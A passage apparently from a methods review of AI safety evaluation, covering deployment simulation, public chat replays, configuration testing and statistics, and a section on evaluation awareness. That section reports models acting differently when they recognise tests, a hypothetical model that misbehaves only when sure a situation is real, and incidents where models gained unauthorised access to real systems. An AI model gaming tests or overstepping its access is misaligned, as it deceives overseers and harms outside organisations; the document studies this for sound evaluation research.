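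Comparing two models' simulated rates can reduce the environment error. If the simulation software inflates or deflates both rates by the same factor, that factor cancels out of their ratio. OpenAI used this approach in its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, which forecast, for example, that the new model would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. The assumption that the factor is the same for both models is a licensing assumption of the kind Pearl and Bareinboim ask for. It could fail if one model relies more on a badly simulated tool.

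OpenAI reports in the same system card that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much. Improving the method therefore makes it harder to keep a record of its accuracy. Running the old version alongside the new one for a single release would solve the problem, though it would take some extra computing.

### Replaying public conversations

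Outside evaluators don't have ChatGPT's records, but they can use WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the resulting rates with the real ones in ChatGPT.

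The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would show more of a given behaviour, compared with 50% for guessing. This is surprisingly good for conversations that were two or three years old, but it would be a weak basis for choosing between two models.

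Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. Most of the forecasts were useful as rough estimates, but 95% of them fell only within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors for these at about 37 times those for the other behaviours. (They also give an average error of 3.6 for all the misalignment categories, so the two figures must average the errors in different ways.)

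The weakness is an example of missing overlap. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Reweighting cannot make them representative of long sessions in which a model edits files and runs programs.

An outside evaluator would probably do somewhat worse than these figures suggest. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with OpenAI's full set of safety software. An outsider would use the API, where the system prompt would differ and the filters might too. An outsider usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the judge used to detect misalignment. Hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error for those behaviours only from 3.6 to 4.0, but made forecasts about concealed uncertainty roughly three times worse.

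Recorded conversations let outsiders put the same ordinary requests to models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulating high-stakes situations, and both tests ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll do not know whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal something about high-stakes behaviour or because Petri's overall scores partly measure ordinary faults.

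The judge may also favour models from its own company, OpenAI. A second judge, o3, gave almost the same ranking, but it is also an OpenAI model. Only the other companies could check whether the rates for their models match real use, because they have the records of those conversations.

### How much users' requests change

WildChat records when each message arrived and roughly where it came from, so researchers can also use it to study how requests differ between periods and groups. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) trained small models on requests from one part of the data and tested them on requests from another. GPT-4o picked the better answer between each model and the same base model trained on requests from the part used in the test.

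They repeated this in 192 settings with three base models. The similarity score in the table is near 0 for very different sets of requests, and averaged 0.96 for random samples of the same data:

| Difference between training and test requests | Similarity | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group (early or late, heavy or light users) | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
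| City or region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Although the overall loss rate was 73%, models trained on older requests lost only slightly more often than they won. The result for user groups is harder to explain, because requests differed less between groups than between periods, yet the losses were twice as high. Part of the reason may be that both models in a time comparison had trained on some of the same early months. Heavy users also tend to send many versions of one template, so a model trained on their messages may have seen near-copies of the test requests.

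Seegmiller and Preum measured the quality of answers from models with at most 14 billion weights, not safety, and they changed the models' training. Deployment simulation keeps the new model's training fixed and changes only the conversations. Seegmiller and Preum's loss rates therefore can't be used to adjust a safety forecast, but they do suggest that the source of a set of requests deserves at least as much attention as its age. WildChat's users found a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a site popular with AI developers, and this may limit the data more than the three years that have passed.

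### Whose conversations the forecasts cover

The main study excluded conversations from the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. It also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and conversations from users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecasts apply to the remaining ChatGPT traffic, in the configuration OpenAI chose for it.

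Within that setting, deployment simulation meets most of the demands of a pragmatic test. It uses real requests in roughly the proportions people send them, and Williams and colleagues found that models rarely take the replayed conversations for tests. But the method varies the model and tries to hold everything else at the product's settings, so it doesn't estimate what happens when a developer writes a new system prompt or a user raises the temperature.

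OpenAI has also used the method for coding, but only internally. Replaying a coding session is difficult because the model may run hundreds of commands, and letting an unreleased model repeat them on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the results of the commands. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and results, and read-only access to network services. A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked these resources and 49.5% when it had them. Guessing would give 50%.

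OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks that used the production version of Codex and its system prompt. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks with GPT-6 Astra and 73 with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But OpenAI warns against treating the result as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, who use the models differently from its staff.

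The system prompt is one likely difference between testing and deployment. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI noted that system prompts emphasising persistence could make the model more prone to exceeding its instructions. A customer who writes such a prompt for a coding agent could see more failures than the simulation of internal use suggests.

API customers could run the method themselves. Before switching to a new model, a bank with a customer assistant could replay last month's conversations with the old and new models, using its own system prompt, filters and sampling settings, and compare the failure rates. It would need its customers' permission to use the conversations this way, and most companies have too few conversations to measure rare failures. But the test would cover the bank's own configuration, which OpenAI's forecast does not cover.

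### What a record of local use would need

No such record exists for people who run models on their own computers. WildChat is the nearest public equivalent, and every conversation in it comes from a hosted service. A useful record of local use would have to include, along with each conversation, the exact weights file (which also fixes the precision), the system prompt, the sampling settings, the software version, and any tools or filters.

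With those details, replaying a conversation might be more accurate than it was at OpenAI. The largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts came from imitating a complicated production system. The software for running local models is often open, so a tester could install the same version and load the same file. Tool use would still be hard to reproduce, because the tester would not have the user's documents or folders.

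The number of conversations would limit what testers could learn. In 30,000 donated conversations, a behaviour as common as calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 would appear about ten times. If the donors used ten configurations equally, each would have about one case. Testers could get more data by replaying all 30,000 conversations in every configuration, but they would have to assume that people with different configurations send similar requests. That assumption is doubtful for someone who has chosen an "uncensored" system prompt.

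Getting consent is harder than building the software. WildChat gave users free access to a model in exchange for their conversations. People with local copies already have the model, and some run it locally to keep their conversations private. Those who agreed to share would probably differ from those who refused in the requests that matter most for safety. System prompts can also contain private details, and conversations may describe friends or patients who never consented. Once a dataset is public, donors who change their minds cannot withdraw the copies that others have downloaded.

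A less intrusive design would keep the conversations on the donor's computer. The program that runs the model could ask for permission to replay a few old conversations with a new version, label the replies with a small local judge, and send back only the configuration and the number of failures. Researchers could not read the replies to check the labels, so they would first have to measure the judge's error rates on public conversations such as WildChat. People who refuse to share anything would still be missing from the results.

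It would be even simpler to ask users only for their settings. If enough users let their software report the weights file, temperature and type of system prompt, testers would at least know which configurations are common and could run public requests in them. The results would not predict failure rates for local users, because the requests would come from other people, but testers would no longer have to guess how the models are run.

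## When the model behaves differently because it is being tested

A test can use the same weights, system prompt and sampling settings as deployment and still give the wrong failure rate, because the model may respond differently when a situation looks like a test. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is probably being tested "evaluation awareness". The term covers three things that can occur separately: a model may be able to tell tests from ordinary use when asked, it may mention the possibility of a test in its reasoning (the text that many models write before they answer), and it may act differently because it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) points out that a model's internal activity can differ between tests and ordinary use without any effect on its behaviour, and that formatting alone can change behaviour.

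People in medical trials also change their behaviour when they are observed. Patients who know that researchers will count their pills may take them more regularly. Blinding hides from participants which treatment they receive, so their expectations affect both groups alike and the comparison between the groups is fair. But participants still know they are in a trial, because they have to consent to it, so both groups may behave differently from ordinary patients.

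Testers can try to hide from a model that it is being tested. If they fail, even a comparison between two models can be misleading, because one may recognise tests more often than the other.

### Recognising a test and mentioning it

Williams and colleagues, who developed OpenAI's deployment simulation, measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. They collected its responses in real ChatGPT conversations, in simulated ones and in six groups of traditional tests. They had a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 classify each complete conversation as a test or real use. They used other copies to search the model's reasoning for statements that it was in a safety test, and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how its work would be overseen or graded.

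| Source of the conversations | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a good score) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
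| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private programming tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The first column shows that the conversations contained enough information to identify a test. It does not show that GPT-5.2 used this information while responding, since nobody had asked it to at that point. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations that looked like tests came from users trying out the model's abilities or wanting help with schoolwork.

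Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 replay its own conversations, whereas forecasts use an older model's conversations. This difference could matter because some models' writing looks more like a test than others'. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had six models judge how test-like one another's real conversations looked. Every judge found those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. The differences between model families remained after the researchers regenerated the last nine messages.

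Li and colleagues also measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, by asking them up to five questions about each of 746 conversations. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

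A new model can identify tests more often than its predecessor when asked, yet mention them less often on its own. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously raised the possibility that it was being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so a company that tracked only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling.

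Donnelly and colleagues studied whether test recognition can be detected when a model keeps it out of its reasoning. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the sign § to its response whenever it recognised a test, and not to discuss tests in its reasoning. They then tried to predict whether the sign would appear from the model's internal activity beforehand. They tried three families of methods, including linear probes, which use a simple formula to compute a score from that activity, but none was reliable. They had built the methods on the original model, so the extra training may have made prediction harder.

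The sign appeared in 99.7% of responses to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but in 5.0% of responses to HarmBench's harmful requests. When the system prompt announced an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. If the sign is reasonably reliable, this model rarely treats plain harmful requests as a test, and its refusal rates on them may be less affected by evaluation awareness than we would expect from the GPT-5.2 figures.

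### Changing how test-like a prompt looks

The simplest way to find out whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested is to tell it about the test. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studied how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to each prompt saying the prompt was part of an evaluation. Almost all the models then mentioned tests more often and gave less biased answers. Most tests contain weaker cues than this note, so the result shows that the belief can change behaviour, but not how much it does so in an ordinary test.

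*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) tried the reverse, making test prompts look more like real use. It started with 371 role-play scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive reference answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each scenario seven times in a conversational style. A linear probe scored how much each version resembled real use, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring version. Six models answered the original and rewritten prompts at temperature 0, and LLM judges labelled each response honest, deceptive or a refusal.

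With the rewritten prompts, deceptive responses fell by about 25 percentage points on average, while honest responses rose by 12.6 points and refusals by 12.8. The drop in deception ranged from 2.7 points for GPT-OSS 20B to 39.1 for Llama 3.3 70B. If recognition caused these changes, the original test made most of the models look worse than they would be in use, which is the opposite of the usual concern.

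But the rewriting also changed the task. In one original prompt, the model has to play an employee who spreads rumours about a colleague and reply to a line of dialogue. In the rewritten version, a user competing for a promotion asks how to damage a colleague's reputation without being obvious. A model that plays the employee but refuses to help the user may simply be treating fiction and advice differently.

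The probe is a second weakness. Even after rewriting, it scored only 26.4% of the prompts as real use, up from 14.8%. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that such probes respond overwhelmingly to the structured layout of benchmarks and fail on free-form prompts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a prompt's wording affects measured honesty, but it only weakly supports evaluation awareness as the reason.

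### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, propose measuring the change in behaviour directly, whatever causes it. Testers give a model the same tasks in test-like contexts and in contexts that resemble ordinary use. If P_T and P_D are the failure rates in the two contexts, the Evaluation Differential is:

ED = P_T − P_D

A negative differential means the model fails more often in use than in tests. Suppose a test finds scheming in 5% of cases and the company's limit is 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, and the model exceeds the limit although it passed the test. A claim that the model is capable of scheming would hold whatever the differential, because the model already schemed in the test.

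The normalised form divides the differential by the typical spread of individual scores, so that researchers can compare behaviours measured on different scales:

nED = ED / (σ + k), where σ = √((σ_T² + σ_D²)/2)

Here σ_T and σ_D are the standard deviations of the scores in the two contexts, and k is a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero. If the failure rate is 5% in testing and 25% in use, nED is about −0.6, a medium-sized effect by the usual convention. If the rates are 0.1% and 1%, nED is about −0.1, which would normally count as negligible even though failures are ten times as common in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend reporting both forms, and the raw rates are much more informative for rare failures.

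A score averaged over test-like and ordinary contexts cannot show the differential between them. Suppose one model always fails in test-like contexts and never in ordinary ones, while another fails half the time in both. With equal numbers of each context, both models have an average failure rate of 50%, but their differentials are 100 percentage points and zero.

Measuring the differential requires a judge that labels the same response the same way in either context, and contexts that differ in how test-like they are. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest checking the second requirement by asking people to tell the contexts apart without knowing which is which. Even if people can't distinguish them, the model may be able to, because it may respond to details that people overlook.

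The closest evidence for a large negative differential comes from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming. They had trained a model to avoid covert actions. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, it took such actions more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they added such reasoning. Part of the training's apparent benefit may therefore have come from the model recognising that it was being tested. But the experiments don't supply P_D, because a test with that reasoning suppressed still isn't ordinary use.

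A selection diagram marks the difference between test and use on the model's response itself, so reweighting the test results cannot correct for it. More realistic requests help only if they remove the cue that the model responds to.

Removing every cue is difficult because the task itself can reveal the test, even when the software is realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, rebuilt the tools and prompts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as test software. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model given one test and one real conversation identified the test only 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But when the tasks gave models a chance to sabotage safety research, all the models tested rated the test conversations as more test-like than real ones.

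A task that looks like a test is less of a problem if people also give it to the model in ordinary use, because the model would then treat it as a possible test there too, and the test would still represent its behaviour. But Souly and colleagues note that many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet.

### A limit on what outside tests can detect

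Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a limit for testers who see only a model's responses. The proof compares a safe model with one that behaves identically except when a request contains a trigger. Let ε be the share of test requests with the trigger, δ the share in use, L the difference in failure rate that the trigger makes, and m the number of randomly drawn test requests. However the testers estimate the failure rate in use, their average error for at least one of the two models is no smaller than:

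(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

Suppose the trigger appears in one in 1,000 test requests and one in ten real requests. The unsafe model always fails when the trigger appears and never fails otherwise, so its true failure rate in use is 10%, while the safe model's is 0%. With 100 test requests, there is a 90% chance that none contains the trigger and both models give the same responses. Testers who then guess a failure rate of 5% will be wrong by five percentage points whichever model they have. The formula guarantees an error of at least 2.3 points, which is lower than five because the proof leaves some slack. Testers would need about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

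The result is much weaker for testers who choose each request based on earlier responses. The bound for them is (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about 0.02 percentage points in the example, because the proof uses a trigger that is as rare in use as in tests. To show that skilled testers can miss a trigger that is common in use, Srivastava has to assume that making the trigger requires a cryptographic secret that the testers don't have.

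Most of the features that distinguish real conversations from benchmarks are not secret. When testers replay real conversations, any trigger in the text appears about as often as it does in use. In the example, this would raise ε from 0.1% to 10%, and 100 requests would almost certainly contain the trigger.

Srivastava also considers testers who can use a probe to detect the trigger in the model's internal activity. The probe's quality, γ, is the share of triggered requests it catches minus the share of other requests it wrongly flags. With γ at 0.8, about 62,000 requests from real use and as many from tests are enough to estimate the failure rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. With γ at 0.1, testers need nearly four million of each. The probes that Donnelly and colleagues tried were not reliably better than chance.

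These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. Testers with access to real requests could instead run the model on a random sample of them and judge the responses. By the same kind of calculation, about 740 requests would give that precision. Access to real requests therefore seems more valuable than access to the model's internals for estimating an overall failure rate.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

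Most work on evaluation awareness looks for models that behave better in tests than in use. A September 2026 assessment by Anthropic describes the opposite problem. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

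In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning often described the real internet as simulated. The September assessment revises this view, concluding that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic also writes that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said.

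The company reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. One model's actions hardly changed as the evidence that the system was real grew stronger, and it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Another model had already recognised that its target was real but assumed it had permission. More evidence that the target was real did not change its behaviour, but an explicit statement that access was prohibited made it stop. A measure of whether models recognise tests would have missed the assumption about permission that affected this model's behaviour.

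Anthropic also tested newer models in simulated versions of the incidents. These models took severely harmful actions less often than the worst of the earlier models, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. The results are hard to interpret because that statement was true. A model might behave this way because it would stop if real people were at risk, or because it calls any environment simulated when doing so helps it complete its task. Anthropic suggests that training may contribute to the error, since many training environments are simulations and a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is uncertain.

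### Recognising tests and recognising real use

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that evaluation awareness undermines conclusions drawn from tests unless testers take steps against it. The steps it lists are making test environments resemble deployment, limiting how much models learn about evaluations during training, and suppressing that awareness.

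A contrary position is that a model's ability to recognise real use is more dangerous than its ability to recognise tests. Suppose a model with harmful aims misbehaves unless it notices a test. If it notices 99% of tests, it will still misbehave in about ten out of 1,000, and the testers will probably catch it. Now suppose it misbehaves only when it is certain that a situation is real. Even if it is certain in only 1% of real situations, it could misbehave in those and still pass every test. In Srivastava's terms, ε is zero and δ is 1%, so adding more test requests never reduces the bound.

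This argument is about what a capable model could do, not about observed behaviour. The model would need harmful aims and the ability to apply the same plan consistently across separate conversations. But the survey's first remedy, making tests more realistic, does have a weakness here, because a model that can't recognise the tests can still recognise a real situation that no test reproduces.

Replaying real conversations helps with part of this problem. When asked, GPT-5.2 classed 94.6% of real conversations and 94.9% of simulated ones as real, so a model that became certain from the text that it was not being tested would probably misbehave in the simulation too. The simulation would miss the misbehavior if the model's certainty came from something the simulation could not reproduce, such as seeing its actions take effect in an outside system.

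The distinction between tests and real use may be too simple. A model with harmful aims would have reason to behave well whenever someone could detect harmful behaviour and retrain it or shut it down, including after release. By that standard, a hosted product whose provider monitors conversations is more like a test than a copy on a private laptop is.

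## Designing and reporting tests for many configurations

The same model can have very different failure rates in a monitored chat product and on a private laptop, so testers have to decide which rate they want to measure before they choose any test requests.

Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, recommend defining this target with an estimand, a term from clinical-trial guidelines for an exact description of the quantity a study will estimate. Their version specifies the measurement, the population it covers, how testers get the data, and how they combine the measurements into one figure. In a safety test, the population has to include configurations as well as requests.

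### Average, worst case or one deployment

Testers might want the average failure rate over actual users, the rate in the worst configuration a user can reach, or the rate in one named deployment. In this invented example, the choice changes which of two models looks safer:

| Configuration | Share of use | Failure rate, model A | Failure rate, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's chat product | 90% | 1% | 2% |
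| Bank's customer assistant | 9% | 4% | 2% |
| Local copy with an "uncensored" prompt | 1% | 80% | 30% |
| Average over users | | 2.06% | 2.28% |

Model A is slightly safer on average, but model B is safer for the bank and in the worst configuration. If the bank chose model A for its average, it would get the less safe model for its own use. Binette and Reiter call this a rank reversal, which happens when an evaluation puts two models in the wrong order on the measure that matters.

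To estimate the average failure rate, testers need to know how common each configuration is, but they don't have to test each one thoroughly. For every response, they can draw a configuration at random in proportion to its use, then draw a request from that configuration's traffic. With 3,000 responses and a failure rate near 2%, the 95% confidence interval extends about half a percentage point either way, however many configurations people use.

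To find the worst configuration, testers have to search, spending more effort wherever failures start to appear. But the highest of many measured failure rates will usually be above that configuration's true rate. Suppose 200 configurations all have a true failure rate of 5%, and testers send 300 requests to each. By chance alone, the highest measured rate will typically be almost 9%, so testers should run the worst configuration again with fresh requests before they report its rate.

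Testers can sometimes avoid searching through many configurations by testing one that is more dangerous than any users can reach. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) suggests giving evaluators a version of the model without safety training, and permission to retrain it, while the public gets only monitored access. If skilled evaluators cannot get dangerous help from that version, users with less access probably can't either. This argument doesn't work for open models, because users can retrain those too.

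The simplest test covers one named deployment. Testers run the model with the deployment's prompt, filters and settings on the kind of requests that deployment handles, and spend their whole budget on that setup.

### The cost of testing every combination

Five temperatures, ten system prompts and four precisions make 200 combinations. If testers send 300 requests to each and sample ten responses per request, they need 3,000 responses per combination and 600,000 in total. At the token counts and Claude Opus 5.5 prices used earlier for the grid of sampling settings, a response costs about 1.4 cents, so the whole test would cost about $8,200. (Testers can vary the precision only if they have the weights, so in practice they would test an open model and pay for computing time.)

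Checking the judge could cost more. Landesberg and Narayan recommended auditing 50 to 200 responses per configuration, or 10,000 to 40,000 responses here. At one response a minute, human auditors would need roughly 170 to 670 hours.

Skipping the audit is risky. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their judge's labels with one author's on 200 responses from two models. The labels agreed on 80% of responses, and the judge caught 76% of the failures the author found. That share could differ under a system prompt that changes the model's writing style.

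Ten responses to one request also provide less information about the average than ten responses to different requests. If ρ is the correlation between responses to the same request, then n requests with m responses each are worth about this many independent responses:

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If responses to the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 responses per combination estimate an average about as precisely as 545 independent responses would. Testers who want an average should use more requests and fewer repeats of each. With one response per request, the full grid needs only 60,000 responses.

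### Testing a fraction of the combinations

Statisticians developed fractional designs for experiments in which each combination of settings is expensive to test, such as those on farms and in factories. Testers run a balanced subset of the combinations, estimate the separate effect of each setting, and add up the effects to predict the results of the untested combinations. The method assumes few interactions, meaning that changing one setting has about the same effect whatever the other settings are.

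Suppose temperature, persona prompt and precision each have two possible values, and testers run four of the eight combinations. The true failure rate is 10% when a high temperature is combined with a persona prompt and 2% otherwise, regardless of precision.

| Temperature | System prompt | Precision | True failure rate | Tested? | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Plain | 4-bit | 2% | Yes | 2% |
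| Low | Persona | 16-bit | 2% | Yes | 2% |
| High | Plain | 16-bit | 2% | Yes | 2% |
| High | Persona | 4-bit | 10% | Yes | 10% |
| Low | Plain | 16-bit | 2% | No | −2% |
| Low | Persona | 4-bit | 2% | No | 6% |
| High | Plain | 4-bit | 2% | No | 6% |
| High | Persona | 16-bit | 10% | No | 6% |

The two four-bit tests average 6% and the two 16-bit tests average 2%, so the testers would conclude that four-bit rounding adds four percentage points. Their predictions match all four tests exactly but are off by four points in every untested configuration. The only sign of the error is that one predicted rate is negative, which is impossible.

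Settings interact in real configurations. The effect of top-p depends on the temperature, and the same scaffold made some models more sycophantic and others less. Testers who use a fractional design should therefore predict the rates for a few untested combinations, then run those combinations to check the predictions. In the example, any one of the four untested combinations would have exposed the error.

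Fractional designs also save less for language models than for crops. Testers could test 50 of the 200 combinations, pairing every prompt with every temperature once and spreading the precisions as evenly as possible. At 3,000 responses per combination, this takes 150,000 responses. But they could instead spread those responses over all 200 combinations, with 750 in each. Each temperature's average would still come from 30,000 responses, and a large interaction would be visible. A fractional design is more useful when each combination takes human work, such as building a scaffold or auditing the judge.

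### Showing that a changed copy is not much worse

Someone who publishes a four-bit copy of a model may want to show that it refuses harmful requests about as reliably as the original. As with Gringras's scaffolds, an ordinary significance test can't show this, because it can miss a real drop in reliability.

Medical researchers also face this problem, and they use non-inferiority trials to show that a cheaper drug is about as good as the standard one. Testers choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept, and assume that the copy is worse by at least that much until the data rule it out. The copy passes if the upper confidence limit for its loss is below the margin.

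If both versions really refuse a share p of harmful requests and the margin is d, the number of independent requests needed for each version is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Setting z₁ to 1.645 gives a copy that is worse by exactly the margin a 5% chance of passing, and setting z₂ to 0.842 gives an equally safe copy an 80% chance. With a refusal rate of 95% and a margin of two percentage points, n is 6.18 × 0.095 / 0.0004, or about 1,470. Halving the margin to one point quadruples n.

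Many benchmarks are too small for this. The smallest margin testers could use is about 3.8 points with the 400 requests that Zhang took from HarmBench, and 7.7 points with the 100 requests in JBB-Behaviors.

Testers need fewer requests if they send the same ones to both versions. They can then replace 2p(1 − p) with the share of requests on which the two versions get different labels. If that share is 4%, about 620 requests are enough.

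Testers need to justify the margin. At a refusal rate of 95%, a two-point drop raises failures from 5% to 7%, a 40% increase. If a company compares each new version only with the previous one, the refusal rate can fall by almost two points each time and every version will still pass a test with a two-point margin. Clinical trial researchers call this "biocreep", and comparing every version with the original prevents it.

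An insensitive test will pass almost any copy. The requests may be so blatant that even a damaged model refuses them, or the judge may label nearly everything a refusal. Testers can check for this by including a copy known to be less safe, such as one of those that Kadadekar found had lost most of their refusals. If that copy passes, the test is too insensitive. Testers also need to include harmless requests, since a copy that refuses everything would otherwise pass.

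### When a test finds no failures

If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so testers who see no failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If testers see no failures in 300 responses, the upper limit on the rate is about 1%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 responses without a failure.

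Three common features of safety tests weaken the limit:

- **Repeated requests.** If 300 requests with ten responses each produce no failures, the limit is 0.1% if all the responses are independent. It is 1% if each request always gets the same result.
- **A judge that misses failures.** If the judge catches only 76% of them, as in the comparison by Broadwater and Broadwater, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4/n.
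- **Many configurations.** If 200 configurations each have no failures in 300 independent trials, the limit for any one of them is 1%. To be 95% confident about all 200 at once, testers have to use about 8.3/n, or 2.8%.

The limit stays above zero even after many tries without a failure. In Broadwater and Broadwater's tests of Qwen 2.5 7B, seven prompts produced a failure in the five-response test but none in the separate 150-response test. This is not surprising, because a prompt with a 1% failure rate has a 22% chance of producing no failures in 150 tries.

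### Putting the assumptions in writing

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form called a BenchmarkCard. A benchmark's designers fill in the first part once, with facts such as who wrote the questions and whether each question is a single message. Anyone planning to deploy a model then notes beside each answer whether it holds in their setting.

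Raman and colleagues distinguish task assumptions, which testers can check with conversation records, from outcome assumptions, which depend on what people do with the answers. Their example is Bean and colleagues' study of medical advice, in which the models alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. That figure fell to 83% when patients' own messages replaced the doctors' descriptions, and to 64% in full conversations. The participants themselves named a relevant condition only 34% of the time. Raman and colleagues attribute 31 percentage points of the loss to task assumptions and 30 to outcome assumptions, so a better benchmark could have revealed only about half of it. They don't expect the same split in other studies.

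They also propose a staged evaluation with five steps:

1. Compare the card with the planned deployment.
2. Collect data on the task assumptions that may not hold.
3. Test those assumptions, and improve the model where performance drops.
4. Rank the outcome assumptions by importance.
5. Test the most important ones in studies with people.

Raman and colleagues suggest testing task assumptions by checking whether benchmark conversations and real ones differ significantly, and argue that a few samples are enough. But a few samples will rarely show a significant difference, so false assumptions would often pass. A non-inferiority test would be safer. Nobody has yet validated the cards, and the one they filled in for the medical benchmark has no questions about system prompts, sampling settings or precision, all of which a card for safety tests would need to cover.

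The validity case proposed by Mukundan and colleagues has more direct consequences. An institution answers seven questions, including what it claims, why the evidence applies locally, and which changes require a new check. An assessor then reaches one of four findings:

| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it |
| The evidence is insufficient | Get more evidence, narrow the use, or don't rely on the claim |
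| The evidence supports a limited use | Permit only that use, and monitor it |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend reliance and reconsider past decisions |

Mukundan and colleagues designed this template for claims about people, such as whether a job applicant is diligent, but its findings also suit safety claims. If a bank's only evidence about its assistant were a test of the developer's chat product, the assessor should find the evidence insufficient. Mukundan and colleagues warn that a completed template provides no assurance on its own.

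In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart proposed a stricter system in which developers would publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, outside experts would review them, and regulators could halt development if the justification were inadequate. They also argue that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, so regulators who applied the rule strictly might have to halt a lot of development.

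### What a report has to record

Nobody can compare a deployment with a test if the report leaves out the test's configuration. Broadwater and Broadwater ran their models through a hosting service, and their paper is unusually open about what they did not keep:

| Part of the test | What the paper reports |
|---|---|
| Weights | The service's name for each model, but not the exact revision |
| Precision | Not retained |
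| Hardware | Not retained |
| System prompt | Full text of the safety prompt, and an instruction that the software added for Qwen |
| Temperature | 0.2 |
| Maximum length | 768 tokens |
| Top-p, top-k and random seed | Not set, so the service's defaults applied |
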